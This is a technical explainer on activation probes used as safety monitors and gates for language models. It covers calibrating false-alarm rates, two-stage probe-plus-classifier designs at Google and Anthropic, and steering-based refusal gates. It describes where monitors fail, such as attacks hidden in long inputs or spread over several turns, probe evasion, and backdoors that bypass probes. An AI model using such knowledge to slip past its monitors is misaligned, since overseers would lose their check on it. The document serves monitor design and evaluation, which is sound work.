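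Controlling the false-alarm rate per task can make detection much harder. When Gao reanalysed the experiment with one attempt per case, the text monitor caught 5 of 14 unsafe cases at the 5% threshold, compared with 2 of 38 with ten attempts per case. The numbers are small and the comparison was made after the main results, but the direction makes sense, because the threshold has to rise when harmless cases have more chances to produce a high score. Ten attempts per case is a stress test, and a company whose agent tries each task only once should calibrate its threshold for one attempt.

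### How many harmless examples are enough

A probe that raises no alarms on 20 harmless requests may still have a high false-alarm rate. If the true rate were 10%, the probe would have about a 12% chance ($0.9^{20}$) of raising none.

In general, a probe with a false-alarm rate of $f$ stays silent on $n$ independent negatives with probability $(1-f)^n$. To be 95% confident that the rate is below $f$, the builder needs enough negatives to make that probability at most 5%:

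$$(1-f)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-f)}$$

| Rate to certify | Negatives needed if none is flagged | If one is flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

For small rates, the number of harmless inputs needed is close to $3/f$. In the example of a million inputs, half of the alarms would be real only if the false-alarm rate were below 0.01%. Certifying that rate would take more than 30,000 harmless inputs with no alarms.

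This calculation assumes that the builder fixed the threshold before looking at these negatives. The builder can instead set the threshold at their highest score. By the rule Gao uses, 59 negatives then give the same guarantee, with 95% confidence, that at most 5% of future negatives will score above the threshold. More negatives allow a lower threshold, which usually catches more targets. With 100, the builder can use the second-highest score, and with 372 the twelfth-highest. In a test with a web-browsing agent, Gao had only 23 independent negatives, too few to certify a false-alarm rate of even 10%, and so set no threshold, although the probe's AUROC was 0.874.

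Ten paraphrases of one leaflet, or ten messages from the same conversation, are not independent examples, and either set is much closer to one example than to ten.

The guarantee also covers only the mixture of inputs that the sample came from. The probe in the million-input example has an overall false-alarm rate of 0.7%, so it would be correct to claim a rate below 1%, even though the probe flags 30% of the neighbouring category. A random sample of 299 inputs would contain only about six from that category. To claim a rate below 5% for requests to proofread a medical leaflet, the builder of the medical-advice probe would need 59 unrelated requests of that kind, none of which set off an alarm.

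The same arithmetic applies to missed targets. If the monitor that caught none of Gao's 38 cases had a true detection rate above 8%, it would have had a more than 95% chance of catching at least one. The two cases missing from Gao's plan make little difference to this result.

### High-stakes probes and a second check

Few probes can meet these standards alone, and McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues don't claim that theirs can in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025). Their probes are meant to detect any conversation in which a model's output could lead to serious harm, including medical and investment advice. They trained the probes on Llama-3.3-70B's activations, using examples written by GPT-4o, and tested them on six other datasets, including medical records and real conversations with chatbots.

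The probes' average AUROC was above 0.91, about the same as that of medium-sized language models used as monitors, and they needed roughly a millionth of the computation. But with a threshold that flagged 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes ones, while the best language model caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither probes nor most of the language models they tested could be used on their own where a false alarm directly affects a user.

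Even these figures are probably optimistic. GPT-4o rated the stakes of each test conversation from 1 to 10, and the researchers dropped those rated 4 to 7, which removed many of the likely borderline cases. When they wrote difficult prompts by hand, the probe flagged a message about using an emergency exit to collect a food delivery, but not the same message with the word "emergency" deleted.

The test sets also contained equal numbers of high-stakes and low-stakes conversations. With that mixture, if a probe catches 43% of high-stakes conversations and flags 1% of low-stakes ones, 98% of its alarms are correct. That share would fall to 69% if one conversation in 20 were high-stakes, and to 0.4% if one in 10,000 were.

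Gao also used data from this benchmark, but had only 69 negatives for calibration. With so few, the lowest threshold that could be certified to keep the false-positive rate within 5% was the highest score among them. At that threshold, a monitor combining a probe with a simple text classifier flagged only 0.7% of the test negatives and caught 64% of the high-stakes inputs. A lower threshold might have caught more.

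McKenzie and colleagues propose using the probe as the first of two stages. The probe scores every conversation, and a language model checks only those with the least certain scores. With one finetuned model as the second stage, checking 40% of conversations worked as well as checking all of them.

Their rule for choosing uncertain cases would not suit ordinary traffic, though. It selects the conversations whose scores are closest to the median. In a balanced test set, the median falls between the two categories, where a second opinion is most useful. When targets are rare, the median falls among ordinary conversations, so the rule would send those to the second stage. Sending the highest-scoring inputs would work better.

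A second check helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the probe. Suppose that in the example of a million inputs, it confirms 90 of the 95 detected targets and wrongly confirms 5% of the false alarms. The system then raises about 440 alarms, of which a fifth are real. But if the second check also mistakes the neighbouring category for the target and confirms half of those 6,000 inputs, only 3% of the final alarms are real. In both cases, the system misses the five targets that the probe missed, because the second check runs only on inputs the probe flagged. The probe's threshold should therefore be lower than if the probe worked alone.

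### Gemini's probes and very long inputs

In their work on cyberattack probes for Gemini, Kramár and colleagues at Google report unusually detailed error rates at a single threshold. They tested the probe they selected, a plain linear probe that averages over all tokens, and Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to act as a classifier.

| Test data | Selected probe | Averaging linear probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
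|---|---|---|---|
| *Harmless inputs flagged* | | | |
| Unrelated short prompts | 0.7% | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| Short near misses | 6.7% | 11.4% | 14.1% |
| Near misses over several turns | 11.5% | 8.2% | 19.7% |
| Very long inputs | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| *Attacks missed* | | | |
| Short | 8.6% | 13.7% | 8.6% |
| Over several turns | 26.3% | 63.3% | 13.5% |
| Inside very long inputs | 3.0% | 99.1% | 6.1% |

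The selected probe flagged near misses about 10 to 16 times as often as unrelated prompts. This was partly deliberate, since the error measure used to set the threshold gave a weight of 50 to a false alarm on an unrelated prompt, 5 to a missed attack, and 2 to a false alarm on a near miss. But near misses had no influence on the threshold, because the data used to choose it contained only short attacks and unrelated prompts. Kramár and colleagues consider occasional false alarms on near misses acceptable. A company whose customers are mostly security professionals would need different weights and would need to include near misses in the data used to choose the threshold.

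A threshold can fail badly when inputs get longer, as the averaging probe's did. The probe missed 13.7% of short attacks but nearly all of the long ones. The long test inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens, mostly code, with a harmful request at the start, at the end or shortly before the end. The probe's false-alarm rate on long inputs was low because it flagged almost nothing of that length.

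Taking the highest token score instead of the average causes more false alarms on long inputs, because each extra token is another chance for a high score. A harmless input of 900,000 tokens will probably contain a few. One probe that added up the maxima of 20 learned token scores missed none of the long attacks, but it flagged 82% of long harmless inputs, compared with 1.1% of unrelated short ones. As a compromise, the selected probe averages scores over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average.

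Training on long inputs also works. A probe that learns how to weight the tokens missed 88% of the long attacks when trained on short inputs and 1.3% when the training data included long ones. Including them took 22 times the resources, so Kramár and colleagues preferred to change the probe's design.

They also combined the probe with a language model, Flash, using two thresholds. The system accepts inputs that score below the lower threshold, raises an alarm on those above the upper one, and sends the rest to Flash. With Flash checking about 8% of inputs, the combination had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost of running Flash on everything. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the reduction in error is less certain than the cost saving.

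When tested separately, Flash missed about half as many multi-turn attacks as the probe but flagged roughly twice as many near misses, which suggests how the two might help each other. A larger model is not necessarily a better judge of near misses, so builders should test the second stage on them as carefully as they test the probe. Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the probes Google now runs in public versions of Gemini.

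### Probes in Anthropic's safeguards

Anthropic has published figures from real traffic for a similar design. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that guards against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe screens every exchange. If it raises an alarm, the system sends the exchange to a second stage instead of refusing. That stage combines a probe with a separate language-model classifier.

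The first stage needs to use little compute because it checks every exchange. An earlier version used a small language model instead of a probe for this stage. That model used about a third as much compute per exchange as the second stage and passed on about 10% of traffic. For every 100 exchanges, the first stage used as much compute as 33 second-stage checks, while the second stage ran only 10. The first stage therefore accounted for 77% of the total, although its only purpose was to reduce that total. The version with probes used an eighth as much compute overall, and less than a fortieth of what a single large classifier would use to check everything.

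Cunningham and colleagues ran the final system on production traffic without letting it act on its results. It flagged 0.05% of traffic, compared with 0.38% for Anthropic's previous system. The false-alarm rate on that traffic was therefore at most 0.05%, and lower if some of the flagged exchanges were real attempts. That is far below the 0.7% of unrelated short prompts that the selected Gemini probe flagged, but the system would still raise 500 alarms per million exchanges. If 100 of those exchanges were targets, as in the earlier example, at most a fifth of the alarms could be real. If alarms were spread at random, a person with a thousand exchanges a year would have a 39% chance of at least one, but chemists and biologists would probably get more than other people.

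The flag rate also doesn't measure how many attacks the system catches. To test that, Cunningham and colleagues used more than 1,700 hours of attempts by people paid to break the system. None of these people found a method that drew out answers to all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. This is good evidence that the system is robust against a determined attacker, but it doesn't show what share of attacks the system detects.

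Anthropic also uses probes against cyber misuse. *Section 3*, an outside summary of the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes probe classifiers that monitor three categories of use. For Claude Opus 5, released in July, the security vendor NeuralTrust describes the same two stages as in the weapons safeguards, where a probe screens all traffic and a language-model classifier checks the conversations the probe flags.

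With Opus 5, Anthropic also changed which requests count as targets. According to NeuralTrust, the safeguards now let any user look for vulnerabilities in source code, but still block the same work on compiled programs, which more often serves attackers. In September, Anthropic made a similar exception for source code in Claude Fable 5.1. The source-code requests thus went from targets to near misses. They closely resemble the remaining targets, since the task is the same and only the form of the program differs. A false-alarm rate measured under the old rule doesn't cover them. To claim a rate below 1% on these requests at the old threshold, a builder would need 299 independent examples of them without an alarm.

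## Using the probe to switch on a safety measure

How much a probe's errors matter depends on the safety measure it switches on, which can be as mild as an added warning or as drastic as a refusal.

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, used a probe to trigger refusals directly. Steering a model towards refusal normally affects every reply, but their method, CAST, steers only when the prompt's activations meet a condition. The part of such a system that decides whether to act is called a gate.

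### How Conditional Activation Steering works

CAST uses two directions in the activations, a condition vector to detect the category and a refusal vector to change the reply.

Lee and colleagues generated 4,050 harmful requests, covering 45 kinds of harm, and paired each with an ordinary instruction from Alpaca. For each layer, they averaged the activations over all of each prompt's tokens, centred the averages around zero, and used the direction along which these varied most as the condition vector for harmful requests.

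When a new prompt arrives, the system compares its activation $h$ at a chosen layer with the condition vector $c$ for that layer. The score is the cosine similarity between $h$ and the projection of $h$ onto $c$. Apart from a squashing function that the researchers apply to the projection, this works out as

$$s(h) = \frac{|h \cdot c|}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert c\rVert}$$

The absolute value discards the sign, which an ordinary linear probe would keep. If $c$ is $(1, 0)$, the activations $(3, 4)$ and $(-3, 4)$ both score 0.6, although their components along $c$ have opposite signs.

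A search then finds the layer, the threshold $\theta$, and the side of the threshold for the target category that together maximise F1 on the training examples. The target category can lie below the threshold. For Hermes 2 Pro, an open model based on Llama 3, the best rule treated a prompt as harmful if its score at layer 7 was below 0.048.

The refusal vector comes from ordinary instructions followed by either a refusal, such as "Sorry I can't", or the start of a helpful reply, such as "Sure! Let me". If the prompt meets the condition, the system adds a multiple of this vector $v$ to the activations in later layers, at every token of the reply:

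$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Otherwise it leaves the model alone. The model makes the comparison only once, while processing the prompt.

Lee and colleagues tested CAST on seven models with 450 harmful requests and 500 new Alpaca instructions. The table shows how often four of the models refused each type of prompt.

| Model | Harmful, no steering | Harmful, always steered | Harmful, CAST | Harmless, no steering | Harmless, always steered | Harmless, CAST |
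|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% | 98.0% | 83.3% | 1.0% | 91.8% | 2.4% |
| Zephyr | 35.8% | 99.3% | 88.2% | 0.2% | 94.8% | 6.8% |
| Danube 3 | 46.2% | 77.1% | 69.8% | 0.6% | 46.0% | 1.8% |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 80.7% | 84.4% | 86.7% | 3.0% | 80.6% | 3.2% |

These figures are refusal rates, but we can use them to estimate the gate's own error rates. Suppose Hermes refuses 91.8% of the harmless prompts that open the gate and 1.0% of the rest. Its overall refusal rate of 2.4% on harmless prompts then means that about 1.5% of them opened the gate. The same calculation gives about 81% for harmful prompts. For Zephyr, the estimates are 7% for harmless prompts and 83% for harmful ones.

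The harmless prompts were easy to classify, such as a request to name two countries that use the euro, and they came from the same collection as the negative examples used in training. These rates are therefore weak evidence of how the probe would handle harmless prompts that closely resemble the ones it should flag.

### Conditions for single categories, and rules that combine them

Lee and colleagues also built condition vectors for five narrower categories: sexual content, legal opinions, hate speech, crime planning and health consultation. They used GPT-4o to rewrite Alpaca prompts to fit each category while keeping their structure and approximate length. For example, "Write three adjectives that describe a day" became "Write three aspects of copyright law" and "Write three actions for a heist". For each category, the negative examples were the other four versions of each prompt and the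 original.

This is a good way to stop a vector from picking up the form of a prompt, but it doesn't separate a topic from a request. The health version of the same prompt is a question about factors affecting digestive well-being, which is closer to a textbook question than to a request for medical advice. A company that used this condition vector for its medical-advice probe should expect the leaflet to trigger the probe.

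The charts of refusal rates by category, which give no exact figures, show that CAST could make Hermes refuse prompts in a chosen category while still answering ordinary prompts. CAST could also suppress refusals in a category by subtracting the refusal vector.

Conditions can be combined. Under an "or" rule, the model refuses a prompt that meets any of several conditions, such as involving hate speech or legal opinion. Each condition can have its own layer and threshold. False alarms accumulate as conditions are added to an "or" rule, as they do over the steps of a task.

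The builder can use "not" to reverse the comparison, so that a health assistant refuses everything except health questions. This worked even on four kinds of request absent from training, including gambling and malware. Reversing the comparison also swaps the consequences of the two errors. If the condition detects 90% of health questions, the assistant wrongly refuses the other 10%, and it answers every off-topic question that causes a false alarm.

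Legal opinions were hard to isolate, and a model restricted to them refused other categories less reliably than a model restricted to hate speech. Lee and colleagues attribute this to distance in meaning, because the restriction generally worked better for categories whose prompts were further from the others. They measured that distance from the text, using a separate model, and had only a handful of categories, so the correlation is suggestive at best. It is still one of the few direct signs that a condition works less well when its category is close in meaning to others.

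The researchers call the method "highly sensitive" to its settings. Thresholds for Hermes fell between 0 and 0.1, while the harmfulness condition for Zephyr worked best between 0.4 and 0.6. Rules that suppress some refusals while adding others also tended to interfere with each other.

### What later gates do on harmless input

The worst published result for CAST is on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. *ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compared three gating signals on data not used to build them. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, CAST's search selected layer 13 and a threshold of 0.25. The gate then fired on so many maths problems that accuracy fell from 74.6% to 0.4%. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, accuracy fell from 82.9% to 1.1%.

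An input far from the target can evidently still activate the gate if the gate's direction happens to respond to it, although Mohammad and Bayazıt's monitor flagged none of GSM8K. The easiest precaution is to run a new gate on every kind of traffic the product receives, however far from the target.

Latent Guard, the next signal tested, compares a prompt's activations with the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts. It had the opposite fault and missed many harmful prompts.

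ALTSTEER's own signal measures how close the model is to refusing. For each layer, the refusal vector is the average activation on harmful requests the model refused minus the average activation on harmful requests it answered. A new prompt's score is the cosine similarity between its activation and the refusal vector at each layer, averaged over all layers. The gate opens if the score is above zero.

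On a mixture of harmful and benign prompts, this gate caught 77% of the harmful ones with Llama and 81% with Qwen. The published precision and recall imply a false-alarm rate of about 2% for Llama and 0.6% for Qwen. When the gate used a single layer instead of averaging over layers, the false-alarm rate was about 20% for Llama, and with Qwen the gate fired on every prompt.

Kwon, Lim and colleagues present zero as a natural threshold that needs no tuning, and it was the best of the five values they tried. But on Qwen, lowering the threshold to −0.1 raises the false-alarm rate from 0.6% to about 90%, and raising it to 0.2 cuts the detection rate to 1%. A modest shift in the scores, which finetuning or a new system prompt might cause, would have the same effect.

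ALTSTEER barely reduced compliance with the harmless prompts in XSTest, which sound dangerous. Llama complied with 93.6% of them with or without ALTSTEER, and Qwen's compliance fell from 96.8% to 95.2%.

However, a gate that opens when the model leans towards refusal will mostly open when the model would have refused anyway. Catching harmful requests that the model would otherwise answer requires a different signal. ALTSTEER did not raise Llama's refusal rate on any of four harmful test sets. Its purpose is to make refusals more helpful, and it did raise the share of replies offering an explanation or alternative from 24.5% to 74.6%. But the share of those replies containing information that could help with the harmful request also rose, from 8.6% to 18%. As a share of all replies, that is a rise from about 2% to 13%.

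Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, replace the yes-or-no gate with a continuous one. For each layer they train a logistic regression to distinguish unwanted text from a control set, which is text that steering should leave alone. Its output $g$, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the steering for each token $t$:

$$t' = (1-g)\,t + g\,T(t)$$

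where $T(t)$ is the fully steered activation. A token with a score of 0.1 moves a tenth of the way. They report a better trade-off between reducing toxic output and keeping the model useful than CAST achieves.

For a continuous gate, the equivalent of a firing rate is the average strength it applies to harmless text, which a builder should measure separately for each kind of near miss. With a threshold of 0.5, a leaflet scoring just below it would get no steering and one scoring just above it would get full steering. With a continuous gate, both get about half. Layers that carry no useful information are a particular risk because their classifiers output about 0.5 whatever the input. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues suggest either accepting moderate steering there or skipping layers whose classifier is inaccurate. Skipping them seems clearly better for a safety measure that should leave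 most traffic untouched.

In *REACT*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) work with models that write out their reasoning before answering. Their gate takes the activation at the third token of the reasoning as input. If the gate fires, the system adds a safety direction to that activation only. The researchers set the threshold so that the gate fired on at most 5% of 90 harmless prompts.

On a version of Llama-8B trained to reason, the gate fired on 4.67% of 500 harmless Alpaca instructions, while a version of CAST built from the same data fired on 1.20%. But the refusal rate on harmless instructions barely changed, from 5.33% without the system to 5.40% with it. On 273 harmful requests, the system raised the share of outputs that were safe throughout from 29% to 82%, compared with 65% for CAST.

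REACT can tolerate the extra false alarms because its edit is mild. Applying the edit to every harmless instruction, without a gate, raised refusals by only 5.3 percentage points, whereas always adding the refusal vector to Hermes raised them by 90.8 points. Each false alarm therefore causes about 0.05 unnecessary refusals on average with REACT's edit and 0.9 with the refusal vector. The ungated edit also lowered the usefulness of replies from 92 to 87 out of 100. None of these harmless instructions were near misses, which the model might well refuse more often after an edit towards safety.

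### Narrow detectors joined by rules

Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *GAVEL*, give up on detecting a broad category such as fraud with one probe. They train a small neural network to recognise 23 narrow elements in the activations, among them making a threat, building trust, taxation and payment tools. A person then writes rules that combine them. The rule for a scam in which the model impersonates a tax office is

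$$\text{threat} \wedge \text{taxation}$$

and the rule for racist content requires that the model is creating content, that the topic is ethnic identity, and that a threat or hate speech is present. A history question about an ethnic group meets only part of this.

For each of nine kinds of misuse, GPT-4.1 wrote 150 conversations that break the rule against it and 500 harmless ones on closely related subjects. With Mistral-7B, GAVEL flagged at most 2% of the harmless conversations in every category. A classifier trained on the same model's activations, with one label per kind of misuse, flagged 7% of the harmless conversations on average and 35% of those in the phishing category.

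CAST flagged 60% on average, but this seems to be partly due to a fault in the set-up. For tax scams its AUROC was 0.08, so it ranked the conversations almost perfectly backwards, and flipping the comparison would have given 0.92. In addition, Lee and colleagues designed CAST for single prompts, whereas these conversations ran for 7 to 18 exchanges.

GAVEL did worse on ordinary conversations than on the near misses. It flagged 8.8% of samples from UltraChat, a large collection of chatbot dialogues, and 0.8% of samples from a collection of everyday conversations. Rozenfeld and colleagues do not explain why it did worse. One possible reason is that any of the nine rules can flag a conversation. If each fired independently on 1% of conversations, together they would flag 8.6%. Another possible reason is that GPT-4.1 wrote both the near misses and the training texts for the elements, so the near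 misses resemble the training data more than real conversations do.

The length of the window may also contribute. Rozenfeld and colleagues usually let it cover the whole conversation, so a threat in a short story and a later question about tax returns would together satisfy the tax-scam rule.

Joining detectors with "and" reduces false alarms on unrelated text. If two detectors each fire wrongly on 10% of inputs, independently, both fire on only 1%. The gain is smaller for near misses, because they usually do contain one of the elements. A sincere question about taxes already satisfies half of the tax rule, so the false-alarm rate is that of the threat detector alone, 10%. Joining detectors also lowers the detection rate. If each catches 95% of cases, both fire on only about 90%.

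A rule is also only as precise as its list of elements. The rule for election propaganda requires content creation and electoral politics, and a neutral summary of a voting system for a school magazine would seem to meet both requirements. The builder can see what went wrong and add an element for persuasion, whereas a false positive from a broad probe doesn't show what to fix.

The detectors add less than 1% to running time. That low overhead is a large part of the case for using activations here, because GPT-4, told what to look for in each category, did about as well on the plain conversations. GAVEL's rules can stop the model, substitute a scripted reply or steer the activations, but the researchers tested only detection.

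### Whether a direction that detects also controls

CAST uses one direction to detect the condition and a separate one to steer the model. Steering with the probe direction would save effort, but it assumes the direction that reveals a behaviour also produces it.

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on Gemma 2-2B-it, a small Google model. They asked it about things that don't exist, such as the capital of Norlandia. A good model would respond that it doesn't recognise the name, but this one often invents an answer.

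A linear probe on the activations separated 50 invented things from 50 real ones with an AUROC of 1.000 from layer 5 onwards, and so did the difference between the two groups' average activations. But adding this difference to the activations made the model decline less often and invent more.

They also built directions from the model's output vocabulary. One, which they treat as another detector, favours cautious openings such as "Unfortunately" over confident ones such as "The". Adding it reduced invented answers from about 70% to 40%. Another favours refusal words such as "cannot" and controls the behaviour better. The cosine similarity between the cautious and refusal directions was 0.12 in this model and ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 across four models. Between the difference of averages and the refusal direction, it was −0.06 in this model, where two unrelated directions would typically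 have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero.

Some of that small similarity may come from the word lists, since both directions favour "I" and count against "The".

Turning the detection direction 15 degrees towards the refusal direction helped. The model then declined 73% of questions about obviously invented names and 60% of those about plausible inventions, such as the Treaty of Valmora. It also wrongly declined one of the 55 questions about real things (1.8%), but this sample is too small to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely.

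For contrast, Galeone and colleagues chose a behaviour that can be both detected and changed with a single direction. When asked for data in JSON format, Gemma wraps it in formatting marks. A direction built from the two competing first tokens shows whether Gemma will use the marks, and adding that direction to the activations removes them every time. None of 100 random directions had any effect.

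Galeone and colleagues tested whether a builder could use the cosine to predict in advance if a probe direction will steer, and they reject the idea. Even for JSON, a direction built from activations was nearly at right angles to the one that worked. Many directions can detect the same thing, and the angle between any two of them does little to predict which will change the output.

Despite its perfect score, the probe may not have detected the model's uncertainty. The invented names are unusual words, and the length of a name's initial vector, before the model has computed anything, was enough to classify 83% of cases correctly. Galeone and colleagues point out that the activations also separate obscure real places from famous ones. But obscure names are rare words too, so the probe may partly be detecting unfamiliar names. There is no particular reason to expect a direction for unfamiliar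 names to make the model admit ignorance.

In REACT's tests on Llama-8B, risky outputs became easier to detect as the reasoning went on, but harder to correct with a fixed safety direction. The AUROC of a probe for risky outputs rose from 0.648 on the prompt to 0.750 at the fifth token. Adding the safety direction increased safe outputs by 55 percentage points at the second token, but by only 27 at the fifth and about 10 at the seventh to ninth.

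Zhang and colleagues traced how the edit at the third token works. In 94% of cases, it changed the next word of the reasoning from "I" to "the". Changing that word without editing the activations produced about 98% of the benefit. Editing the activation but forcing the original word produced almost none. The edit works mainly by changing how the reasoning opens, and the rest of the reasoning follows from that opening.

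### Testing whether the model needs the direction

A forum post proposes an extra check for anyone who relies on a probe to control behaviour. Adding a direction shows that a push along it is *sufficient* to change the output. To find out whether the direction is *necessary*, the builder removes it from the activations and sees whether the behaviour stops:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot w)\,w$$

where $w$ is the probe direction scaled to length 1.

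A probe can pass the usual tests and still fail this one. Suppose harmless requests have an average activation of $(0, 0)$, harmful ones average $(3, 4)$, and the model refuses whenever the second number exceeds 1. The second number varies more within each category, so training puts most of the probe's weight on the first, giving $w = (0.96, 0.28)$.

| Test | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | The scores are 0 and 4 | The probe separates the categories |
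| Steer | $(0,0) + 5w = (4.8, 1.4)$ | The model refuses a harmless request |
| Remove | $(3,4) - 4w = (-0.84, 2.88)$ | The model still refuses the harmful request |

Steering works only because a strong push along $w$ happens to move the second number far enough.

In the proposal's small experiments on refusal and sycophancy, directions that could steer a model sometimes failed the removal test. The post has not been peer reviewed, and a failed removal test is hard to interpret because later layers may rebuild what was removed.

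The removal test also matters less for a safety trigger than the post implies. A probe that starts a refusal, a second check or a log entry only needs to detect its target. CAST's condition vector could fail the test and still be a good condition. Necessity matters if a builder wants to suppress a behaviour by removing the probe direction, or if an auditor wants to claim that the probe has found what drives the behaviour. Passing the test would not fully establish the auditor's claim, because a backdoor can drive behaviour through a signal that the probe misses.

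### Matching the action to the errors

In the earlier example of a million inputs, the probe raised about 73 false alarms for each target it caught. If an alarm starts a second check, each catch requires about 73 extra model calls, which take little compute. If an alarm starts a refusal, the company refuses about 73 legitimate requests for each target it stops. That might be defensible when the target is help with a biological weapon, but it is hard to defend when the target is medical advice.

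How well the probe has to separate the target from its near misses therefore depends on the action. If scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both categories, a detection rate $d$ together with a false-alarm rate $f$ requires a separation, in standard deviations, of

$$\Phi^{-1}(d) + \Phi^{-1}(1-f)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a share of the bell curve back into a number of standard deviations. The table applies this with a detection rate of 90%. The tolerable rates are rough judgements for a general-purpose product, and a builder should replace them with their own.

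| Action | Cost of a false alarm | Tolerable rate on near misses | Separation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log the exchange | Storage, perhaps a reviewer's time, some loss of privacy | 30% | 1.8 |
| Run a second check | One more model call and a short delay | 10% | 2.6 |
| Steer mildly | A somewhat worse reply | 5% | 2.9 |
| Refuse | A legitimate user gets nothing | 1% | 3.6 |
| Stop an agent | An unfinished task, possibly with half its effects already in place | 0.1% per step | 4.4 |

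By this standard, the broad probes in Schwarz's experiment were too weak even for logging, with a separation of 0.7 to 1.5 on matched pairs. The classifiers trained on those pairs had a separation of about 2.9 or more. They could support a second check or mild steering, but a builder would want better evidence before using them to trigger refusals.

Stopping an agent requires the lowest rate of false alarms because a long task gives the probe many chances to raise one. Stopping partway can also do damage, for example if the agent has cancelled one flight but not yet booked the next. Pausing to ask the user avoids most of this damage and could tolerate more false alarms.

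Steering is the hardest entry to place because its harm ranges from almost none to a refusal or a wrong answer to a maths problem. The builder can measure this harm by applying the steering to a few hundred near misses without the gate. Multiplying the result by the gate's false-alarm rate on those near misses gives the expected harm. If a gate fires on 30% of leaflets, and steering affects leaflets as it affects ordinary instructions, an edit as mild as REACT's would cause between one and two extra refusals per hundred leaflets, and the refusal vector in Hermes would cause about 27.

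Steering also makes the probe's false alarms harder for users to notice. Users can rephrase or complain when the model refuses, but they may never notice that a steered answer is slightly evasive. The builder should therefore log every use of steering, or it will have no record from which to count false alarms.

A safety measure that the probe switches on does not help when the probe fails to flag an input, and inputs or training can be designed to evade the probe. If a single miss would be serious, the builder also needs a safeguard that does not depend on the probe, such as limits on what the agent can do without approval.

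One probe can trigger several actions, each at its own threshold. A deployment using the medical-advice probe might log everything that scores above 0.3, add a line about seeing a doctor above 0.5, and pass conversations above 0.8 to a more careful system. Each threshold then needs its own measurement of the false-alarm rate on near misses.
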